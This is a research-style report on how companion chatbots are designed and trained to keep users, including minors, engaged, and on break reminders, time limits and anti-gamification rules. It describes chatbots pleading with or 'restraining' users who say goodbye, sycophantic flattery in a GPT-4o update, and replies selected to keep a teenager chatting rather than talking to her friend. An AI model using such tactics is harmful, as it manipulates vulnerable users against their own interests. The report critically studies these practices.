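# Engagement-maximising design in companion chatbots, and break reminders, time limits and anti-gamification rules for minors

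## Companion chatbots, their young users and how engagement is measured

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Users tell it about their day, ask it for comfort or advice, act out stories with it or flirt with it. Some apps exist for this purpose, such as Character.AI, which lets users talk with fictional characters. Other people use a general assistant in the same way. Most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, but a 14-year-old who tells it every evening how school went is using it for company. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps and found more than 450 who chatted with ChatGPT as they would with a friend.

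*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) classifies systems by behaviour rather than product type, because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". Lawmakers have not agreed on which chatbots to cover. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with companion bot laws, and the laws in five of them cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

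An operator is the company or person that makes a chatbot available to users. A minor is a person under 18, except where a survey or law sets another age. Engagement-maximising design means features or training that an operator chooses because they increase how much time users spend, how many messages users send or how often users return.

### How many minors use chatbots, and how many use them for company

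The most quoted figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report from Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's online safety. It presents a nationally representative survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. The survey described companions to the teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT if they used it that way but excluded homework helpers. By this definition, 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

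A few months later the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages more broadly about AI chatbots of any kind. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% ever used one and about three in ten did so every day. In the same survey, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

These results conflict. Companion users are a subset of chatbot users, so 72% cannot have used a companion if only 64% use any chatbot. Sampling error and the difference between having tried something and using it may account for part of the gap. Confusion over the term "companion" probably explains the rest. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have mixed up companions with ordinary ChatGPT, though he thought the true number was still large.

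The two surveys agree much better on specific activities. Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support and 18% used them to practise conversation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 12% of teenagers in the Pew survey had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation, compared with 57% who had searched for information and 54% who had got help with schoolwork. About one in eight is therefore a better estimate of the share of US teenagers who turned to a chatbot for emotional support in 2025 than any figure based on the 72%.

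Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 67% had used a chatbot, ranging from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Of the children who used AI in any form, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. These figures include children who did so "less than once a month", some of whom may have tried it only once or twice, so the difference from Pew's 12% may not reflect a steep rise. Only about 11% of all the children did it weekly or more, and only 5% said they would go to a chatbot first about their feelings.

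In October 2026 the same group's Youth AI Safety Institute published *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a survey of another 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used "an AI chatbot or companion" in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Among 9-year-olds, 36% had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Because the question merged chatbots with companions, these figures are an upper bound on companion use. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey.

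Data from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, show how much wording can change a result. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of about 5,500 students used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them either for companionship or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Months earlier, JED had previewed the research with a much narrower measure, reporting that more than one in ten talked to AI for companionship. A student who asks ChatGPT to organise her homework because she feels overwhelmed could count towards the first figure but not the second. The students came from schools enrolled in JED's programmes, so neither figure is a national estimate.

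Neugnot-Cerioli cites a UK survey of 1,000 children in which 64% of those aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, mostly for schoolwork and information. In the same survey, 35% said chatting with one felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help, 50% said this.

### What the logs add

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) avoids surveys' dependence on memory and candour by using data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. The study followed 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 32% opened an AI app. ChatGPT had 1,632 users, compared with 172 for PolyBuzz, 128 for Character.AI and 58 for Talkie, the leading companion apps.

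The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on AI apps, or about eleven seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes, about thirteen times the median, because a small number of children used the apps much more than the rest. The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day.

The logged average of eleven seconds is far below the Youth AI Safety Institute's figure of about an hour, but the two measure different things. The institute counted only children who had used AI on the day before the survey, so its figure describes a day of use rather than a typical day. The logged average almost certainly includes many idle days. The logs also consist mainly of typing time, and someone in a long role-play spends much of it reading, so the logs understate time in the conversation, perhaps badly.

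The later keystroke study, by Maheux and colleagues, used data from the same monitoring app from January to September 2025. It classified children's typing by "app-day", meaning everything one child typed into one app on one day. Some 62% of app-days involved using AI as a tool, 15% sexual role-play, 8% romantic role-play and 6% friendly chat. Role-play was more common among the youngest children, with sexual role-play on 11% to 19% of app-days for those under 12. Children also typed more words on days with violent or sexual role-play than on days when they used AI as a tool. The sample covers only families who pay to monitor their children, so the shares may differ elsewhere, and the researchers suspect they are higher.

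### Four measures of engagement

A session is one continuous period of use, and session length is how long it lasts. Messages per session is the number of messages the user sends in that period. Daily time is the total length of all sessions in a day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given number of days. For example, if 1,000 people first open an app on 1 March and 300 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 30%.

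These measures can move independently, though people often speak of "engagement" as if they rose and fell together. Here are three days from the log of a fictional 15-year-old who first opened a companion app on day 0.

| Day | Sessions | Length of each | Messages in each | Daily time | Back in the app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 min | 60 | 90 min | first use |
| 7 | 6 | 20 min | 10 | 120 min | yes |
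| 30 | 1 | 1 min | 1 | 1 min | yes |

Between day 0 and day 7, the average session shrinks by more than three-quarters and messages per session fall from 60 to 10, but the user's total daily time rises by a third. An operator could truthfully report that sessions had become much shorter. On day 30, the user sends one greeting and leaves, and a retention metric counts that visit the same as the two hours of use on day 7.

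Session length also depends on how long a pause must be to end a session. Suppose the six 20-minute sessions on day 7 were 15 minutes apart. They count as six sessions if 10 minutes of inactivity ends a session, but as one session of 195 minutes if the cut-off is 30 minutes. A rule triggered by three hours of continuous use would apply to this user only with the 30-minute cut-off. Maheux and colleagues chose whole days as their unit partly because any cut-off would have been arbitrary.

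The median child in the keystroke study sent 6 messages per app-day, while the mean was about 45 and the maximum was 2,865. A rule aimed at very heavy use could greatly help the children it reaches without changing the median.

### Three routes to harm

Long sessions are the most obvious route to harm, because the hours probably come out of sleep, schoolwork or time with friends. In the Aura logs, one child in eight had used an AI app at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

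Emotional attachment can cause harm in much less time. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn to deal with people through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and is concerned that a system that is always available and nearly always agreeable deprives them of that practice. Ten minutes a day could be enough to do this if a teenager would otherwise have spent them making up with a friend. Robb and Mann found that a third of companion users had at some point discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. However, 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent less.

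The third route is to reward use through gamification, which means adding game features such as points, levels, streaks and collectible items to a product that is not a game. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day, which gives the user a reason to open the app other than wanting to talk.

How an app times its rewards matters as well as what they are. An app that hands out collectible cards could give one for every tenth message, which is a fixed schedule, or give each message a one-in-ten chance of earning one, which is a variable schedule. A user who sends 100 messages can expect ten cards either way. On the fixed schedule, a user who has just won a card knows that the next nine messages will earn nothing, so it is a good moment to stop. The variable schedule has no such moment, because the next message always has the same chance of earning a card.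 Any ten messages in a row have a 35% chance of earning no card, and any thirty have a 4% chance. A user who has gone without a card for a while cannot tell when the next one will come.

In the classic laboratory experiments, animals on variable schedules of this kind kept responding at a high, steady rate, while animals on fixed schedules tended to pause after each reward. These experiments don't establish whether teenagers collecting cards in a chat app behave the same way. The chatbot's replies may also work as variable rewards, since users can't predict which message will get a funny or affectionate answer, and a ban on points and cards would not change that.

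### The chain of causes behind every rule

Legislators have several tools. A break reminder is a notice during use that suggests the user stop for a while. It often accompanies an AI-status notice, a separate measure that tells users they are talking to a machine. A time limit ends or blocks use after a set time. An anti-gamification rule bans reward systems meant to prolong a minor's use. Washington State's law also uses the term "manipulative engagement technique" for chatbot conduct that starts or prolongs an emotional relationship with a minor, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. Rules that apply only to minors need some form of age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a minor.

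All these rules rest on three assumptions: a feature raises use or attachment, that use or attachment harms some minors, and the rule changes the feature or the use. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Proof that streaks raise daily use, for example, doesn't show that the extra use hurts anyone or that a pop-up would help.

The best evidence on whether a feature affects use comes from comparing similar users with and without it, ideally assigned at random. Usage logs cannot replace this comparison. For example, children type more on days when they role-play, but role-play may take more words than a homework question, or attract children who would write a lot anyway.

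It is harder to establish that chatbot use causes harm, because children who are already unhappy may seek out chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI rarely or never, but warned that a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

The last link can fail even if the other two hold. Users may swipe away every notice that the law requires an operator to show. A limit on one app may lead users to switch to another; one child in the keystroke study used fifteen apps. Protections for minors don't help a 12-year-old whom the operator mistakes for an adult.

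## How apps lengthen use: Chai's training method and the reward features of Replika, Talkie and Grok

An operator can lengthen use by changing what the chatbot writes or by adding rewards around the conversation. The most detailed public account of the first method comes from Chai, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's research team built a system to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking and tested it on the app's users.

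The chatbot was GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. The team trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Far stronger models exist today, but the method works with any model that can write more than one reply to the same message.

### How leaving becomes a label

Training of this kind needs examples marked good or bad. Companies often pay people to rank replies, which is slow and expensive. Irvine and colleagues instead used the behaviour of Chai's users. Each of their 50 million records contained a conversation up to one of the chatbot's replies and what the user did afterwards. They tried three ways of turning that behaviour into a label of 1 for an engaging reply or 0 for an unengaging one.

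Under the continuation label, a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages, where K is a number the researchers choose. Suppose a user sends ten messages, reads the tenth reply and leaves. If K is 1, the first nine replies get a 1 and the tenth gets a 0. If K is 2, the ninth gets a 0 as well. Under the retry label, a reply gets a 0 if the user presses a button to have the chatbot write a different one, and a 1 otherwise. For the rating label, Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply gets a 1 if its rating reaches a set threshold.

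None of these labels measures whether the conversation did the user any good. If a teenager leaves because dinner is ready, the label counts the last reply as a failure, but such errors are mostly random and average out over millions of records. Systematic errors remain. For example, if people write more when a character alarms them or picks a quarrel, the continuation label will consistently count those replies as engaging.

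### Choosing among four replies

The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that estimates how engaging a reply will be. Its input is the recent conversation plus a candidate reply, *r*. Its output is a probability:

R(*r*) = P(label = 1, given *r* and the conversation so far)

Chai's chatbot normally wrote four replies to each user message. The reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The reward model filtered the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself.

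Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her best friend ignored her at lunch. The replies and scores below are invented. The scores use the continuation label with K set to 1, so each one estimates the chance that she will write back.

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds painful. Could you ask her what happened?" | 0.88 |
| "Friends can be like that sometimes." | 0.88 |
| "Had you two argued about something?" | 0.91 |
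| "I would never ignore you. Tell me everything she did." | 0.93 |

She sees the last reply. Without the filter, she would get one of the four at random, with an average score of 0.90. The gain is only three percentage points, but it applies at every turn. If the chance of writing back is always *p*, the average conversation contains 1/(1 − *p*) user messages. That is 10 messages when *p* is 0.90 and just over 14 when it is 0.93, an increase of 43%.

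The suggestion that she talk to her friend ties for the lowest score because she would then be texting her friend instead of the chatbot. A funny or interesting reply could have won instead if users tended to answer it. The example shows what the method allows, but Chai's filter may usually have chosen something more innocent.

### What Chai's tests found

Irvine and colleagues evaluated the filter with A/B tests, in which an operator randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. One group got the plain chatbot and the others got the same chatbot with a filter. The researchers counted messages per conversation for at least twelve hours. They then put the most promising filters through a longer test, which had at least 10,000 new users in each group and tracked who came back over thirty days.

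A reward model trained on 12 million records with the continuation label made conversations 51% longer. The same amount of data with the retry label gave a 21% increase, and the best version of the rating label gave about 10%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is a gain of "up to 70%", but most of the results it lists are well below that. The paper is an unfinished draft in places, with "X%" where a number should be.

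One thirty-day experiment compared continuation, retry and a combination of the two. The figures are changes relative to users who had no filter.

| Filter favours replies after which the user... | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

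These are relative gains. If 300 of 1,000 users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 391. The retention figures have a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, so the differences between filters are less certain than the finding that they all worked.

The filter that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Removing replies that users disliked barely changed conversation length but doubled the gain in retention. An operator judged on monthly users would therefore have good reason to care about more than long sessions, and a law that regulated only session length would miss much of this training's effect.

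Because Chai assigned users at random, the tests are strong evidence that choosing replies for engagement raises engagement. They offer no evidence about harm, because the researchers did not measure mood, loneliness, sleep or time with other people. The researchers also did not report users' ages, so the results don't show whether minors responded more strongly than adults. They counted messages rather than minutes, so the effect on time spent in the app each day is unknown.

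### Training on users' approval since 2023

Operators seldom publish what they train their chatbots to achieve, so the later record is incomplete. Chai was still refining its measures of engagement in January 2024. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper about combining several smaller chatbots, acknowledges that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest" and adds another measure, average time spent per visiting user. Like message counts, time spent doesn't show whether a user found comfort in the app or used it compulsively.

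Meta published a method similar to Chai's a year later. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. Unlike Chai, Meta used the reward model's scores to retrain the chatbot, and combined them with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

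In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a moderate weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one, and safety scores also slipped.

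The retrained chatbot also overused the word "bye". People often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heavily trained version used the word about four times as often as the original, and in some conversations repeated it turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. Both retrained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Both companies trained on user behaviour, but Chai's continuation label would have pushed a chatbot to prolong conversations rather than end them.

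The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard evaluations looked good and users in the A/B tests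 seemed to like it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the version that won. OpenAI's account leaves this out. If the employees are right, return visits influenced the product even though OpenAI has not said that it trained the model on them. Choosing the most popular of several finished models resembles Chai's choice of the best of four replies, except that it happens once per update instead of once per message. A company that chooses models this way could truthfully say that it does not train for engagement and still get much of the effect.

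OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement only if long-term satisfaction means something other than users coming back. The pressure for growth continued after the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

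### Points, levels and cards

Reward features are easier to study than training because anyone with an account can see them. Replika, an app built around a single customisable companion, has one of the best-documented systems. Its help page *What is XP and how does it work?*, still online in July 2026, explains that users earn experience points by chatting, with no daily limit, and that points raise the companion's level. The page also links the points to the relationship: "More interaction means a happier Replika with a better mood!"

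Replika users earn coins at each new level, with a bonus every tenth level, and spend them on clothes and furniture for the companion or on changes to its personality. The app also rewards users for opening it each day and gives them a surprise item on the seventh consecutive day, after which the count restarts. In a separate feature, Quests, users complete set tasks to collect coins and gifts, which Replika describes as "hidden in mysterious spheres".

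Users earn experience points by talking, so longer conversations earn more. They get the daily reward just for opening the app, which is also enough to keep up the operator's retention figures.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found similar features elsewhere. In November 2025 they tested five popular companion apps with a fixed script, recording each screen before and after paying for a subscription. Replika, Linky and Paradot all had daily rewards and relationship levels. Linky went furthest, with leaderboards, slot-machine games and random draws for cards of varying rarity. Nomi had no games, levels or shop, but when the tester said they were leaving, its chatbot pleaded with them to stay.

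Talkie, a role-play app from the Chinese company MiniMax, also sells random draws. The technology news site KrASIA reported in 2024 that users could pay for a "gacha" system of companion cards, named after Japanese capsule-toy machines, where buyers see which toy they got only after paying. A product manager at another company told KrASIA that Talkie was a "companion game" rather than an AI app. A Talkie manager claimed 80% retention among users who engaged with the app for a week, but that figure covers only people who were already keen, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the cards.

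Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has animated companions. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) describes how users raise their relationship level, which works as an affection score, by talking to a companion and doing things it "likes". Users who keep up a streak unlock clothing for the character.

Whether these rewards are fixed or variable depends on what the user wants. Every draw in a gacha system produces a card, so the schedule is fixed for a user who wants any card but variable for one who wants a particular card. If that card turns up in 1% of draws, getting it takes 100 draws on average, and 37% of users still won't have it after 100. Replika's seventh-day gift has surprise contents, but it arrives on a known day and further chatting doesn't bring it closer.

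| Feature | What earns it | Schedule | Latest evidence that it was live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika points and levels | Chatting | Fixed | July 2026 |
| Replika daily reward | Opening the app | Fixed, with surprise contents on day 7 | November 2025 |
| Replika quests | Completing set tasks | Fixed, with hidden contents | Undated company post |
| Linky cards and slot machines | Spending in-app currency | Variable | November 2025 |
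| Talkie cards | Paying for draws | Variable for any particular card | 2024, with weak evidence since |
| Grok clothing | Keeping up a streak | Fixed | January 2026 |
| Grok relationship level | Talking and pleasing the companion | Mostly fixed, less predictable where users must guess what it "likes" | January 2026 |

The entry for Talkie is the least certain. The consultancy ChoZan says in an undated page, *AI Roleplay Chat*, that card draws and event-limited currency drive daily logins. The page also discusses 2025 revenue, so Talkie was probably still using the cards after the 2024 report, but a consultancy's marketing page is poor evidence of their effect on logins.

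Most of these products were nominally for older users. In 2024 the App Store listings for *Talkie AI* and *Replika* both carried a 17+ rating, which may have changed since. Some of the children in the Aura logs had used Talkie anyway. Grok's app was rated 13+ in Apple's store, and users who gave an age under 18 could reach only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. This restriction would have kept them away from Ani, but the app accepted any age a user entered, and the website did not check age at all. Common Sense Media's testers also found that in long conversations with teenage accounts, Good Rudi began to respond with the voices and sexual content of the adult companions.

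### What research on addiction and loot boxes can show

None of this shows that the rewards lengthen use. Rauh and colleagues examined interfaces and did not measure users' behaviour, and their annotators disagreed about whether some common features, such as locking functions until a user reaches a certain level, were manipulative. The closest evidence comes from people who say they cannot stop using chatbots and from players of video games.

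*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use as addictive, and identified three patterns. In 125 cases, users were immersed in invented stories and characters (escapist role-play). In 86, they had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner (pseudosocial companion). In 13, they were drawn in by the endless supply of answers (epistemic rabbit hole). The remaining accounts did not fit a clear type.

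Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. The reasons people kept using chatbots seemed to differ by type. Role-players wrote about being able to customise every scenario and run many stories at once, while people attached to a companion wrote about constant agreement and validation. A ban on points and cards would not remove these features, because they are part of the conversation itself.

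Earlier research that Shen and colleagues summarise also points to notifications and unpredictable replies. Users can ask for another version of any answer without knowing what they will get. Chai recorded those requests as a sign of dissatisfaction, but some users may enjoy the unpredictability.

The study's percentages describe only people who chose to post about addiction on Reddit, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The study also cannot show that a design feature caused anyone's difficulty. Some critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is little evidence so far that chatbots have seriously impaired people's lives. The accounts are still useful because they describe how people experience a harmful pattern, and they suggest that a single remedy is unlikely to suit every type.

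Researchers have studied random rewards for longer in video games than in companion apps. A loot box is a package of virtual items, often paid for, whose contents the player learns only after opening it. Surveys of players, including some of teenagers, have repeatedly found that those who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on questionnaires about problem gambling. The finding is consistent enough to justify concern about selling random draws to children.

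The surveys linking loot boxes to gambling problems do not establish what causes the link. Loot boxes may lead some players towards gambling, people who already have a gambling problem may be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people may be prone to both. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to chatbots, because the surveys mostly concern money, whereas the worry about companions is mainly about time and attachment. Talkie's paid card draws are close to loot boxes, while Replika's levels involve no gamble. Linky falls in between because it gives users currency for returning each day and lets them spend it on random draws, so a child with no money can gamble by using the app daily.

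An operator could test the effect of random rewards directly by giving one group of adult users a card after every tenth message and another group the same number of cards at random, then comparing how long they chatted and whether they later wished they had stopped sooner. Chai collected its first results on conversation length in about twelve hours, so technical difficulty is not the obstacle to such a test.

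### When more use means a better product

Operators can reasonably reply that people return to things they find useful or enjoyable. A teenager who writes stories with a chatbot every weekend may simply like writing stories. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

Some of Chai's own results support this view. When the researchers slowed the app by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Making an app faster therefore counts as engagement-maximising if judged by its effect, though few people would call it manipulation. Removing replies that users had rejected similarly brought people back more often without making their conversations much longer. A rule against everything that raises engagement would forbid many ordinary improvements.

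But engagement, which is decent evidence of quality when an operator only observes it, becomes much weaker evidence once the operator optimises the product for it. At Meta, replies that earned hearts also tended to be helpful, but optimising hard for hearts made the chatbot less helpful because it learned easier ways to earn them. Similarly, users approved of individual answers from an OpenAI model that the company soon judged unfit for release.

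Frequent use and enjoyment also don't always go together, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey showed. Some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues collected are more extreme. One person described repeatedly deleting a chatbot app and downloading it again, and each return would count as a success in a retention figure.

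## What companion apps say when a user says goodbye

When a user types "I have to go now" to a companion chatbot, the reply can accept the goodbye or discourage the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected such replies from popular apps and tested some of them on volunteers.

In a preliminary study of real conversations on three apps, nearly a quarter of users announced they were leaving. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives a lower range of 11% to 20%, depending on the data set, but says the share passed half on some apps after longer conversations.

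### How the researchers collected the replies

The "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract were goodbyes from simulated users, to which real chatbots replied. In each conversation, a GPT language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of casual messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps: Replika, Chai, Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. Each conversation started afresh, so the apps could not draw on earlier ones. On Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters shown on the screen.

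Two authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and then classified the replies independently. They agreed on almost all of them and excluded the rest from the analysis.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
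| Fear of missing out | Offers to show the user a selfie it took today | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once.

PolyBuzz's characters replied manipulatively to goodbyes 59% of the time and Talkie's 57%. The rate was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

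These rates include both mild and alarming replies. "Why? Are you going somewhere?" could be ordinary curiosity, while attempts to restrain the user made up about 5% of replies on the five apps that used any tactic. Some of the differences between apps may come from their characters. For example, a vampire character who seizes the user's arm may be following a description that another user wrote.

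If 11% to 20% of conversations end with a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, users get such a reply in roughly 4% to 7% of conversations. Someone who chats three times a day would get one about once a week.

The study does not establish that any operator intended these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, training that favours engagement or unplanned side effects. Chai is a difficulty for the training explanation because its published method favoured replies that users answered, and people tend to answer a plea to stay, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Chai may have changed its training since 2023, or goodbyes may have been too rare in its data to have much effect. The wellness app Flourish let users leave, so a companion need not use these tactics, but one such app is not enough evidence that commercial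 aims explain the other chatbots' behaviour.

### Testing the replies on volunteers

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers built a chatbot, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025, 1,161 adults (average age 42) each chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. A pop-up then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation by pressing a button, or carry on for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time, but did not know this in advance.

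All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. The last column below comes from a separate experiment on how the tactics harm the operator.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
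| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14x". That figure is the increase in the number of messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The average participant sent about three more messages, of roughly five words each, and stayed 82 seconds longer. A user who got this reply every evening and always reacted the same way would spend about 40 extra minutes a month in the app. The effect would probably fade as the trick became familiar, though nobody has tested that.

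The comparison with a neutral reply also favours the fear-of-missing-out tactic. The neutral reply wished the participant a calm and peaceful day, which needs no answer. The fear-of-missing-out reply stopped before its point, so anyone who wanted to hear the rest had to write back. A friendly question might have kept people talking too, but the study didn't test one, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from leaving the conversation open.

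### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing it. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether a reply increased a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

Curiosity partly explained why people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger partly explained why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short bursts of protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers did not assign feelings at random, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies prolonged conversations.

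The questionnaire left out politeness, which may have mattered more than any of the four factors it measured. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of them, answered politely in 43%, showed curiosity in 31% and reacted negatively in 15%. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another assured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

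A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, repeated the fear-of-missing-out test after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The effect was about the same in both cases, so the tactic does not need an established relationship. Participants stayed longer when Jessie used it, and their curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 without it. Their expected enjoyment averaged about 57 with or without the tactic.

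Curiosity is also less likely to keep people in the conversation if they sense an intention to manipulate them, according to the abstract of a newer version of the paper in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

### What the tactics cost the operator

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated the company behind it. When the app pleaded with the user or tried to restrain them, readers were much more inclined to stop using the app, to warn other people about it and to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond also made readers more likely to leave and to complain.

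Readers rated the fear-of-missing-out reply, which had kept people longest, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them measurably more inclined to leave or complain. An operator worried about its reputation would therefore have good reason to stop using replies that plead with users to stay, but keep using ones that hint they will miss something. However, the readers were reacting to a few lines about a fictional company, and people attached to a real companion may tolerate much more.

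### Longer relationships and younger users

A 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot called Jessie is a poor model of a relationship that has lasted a year. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When another tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. She said this frightened her even though she knew the character was not real.

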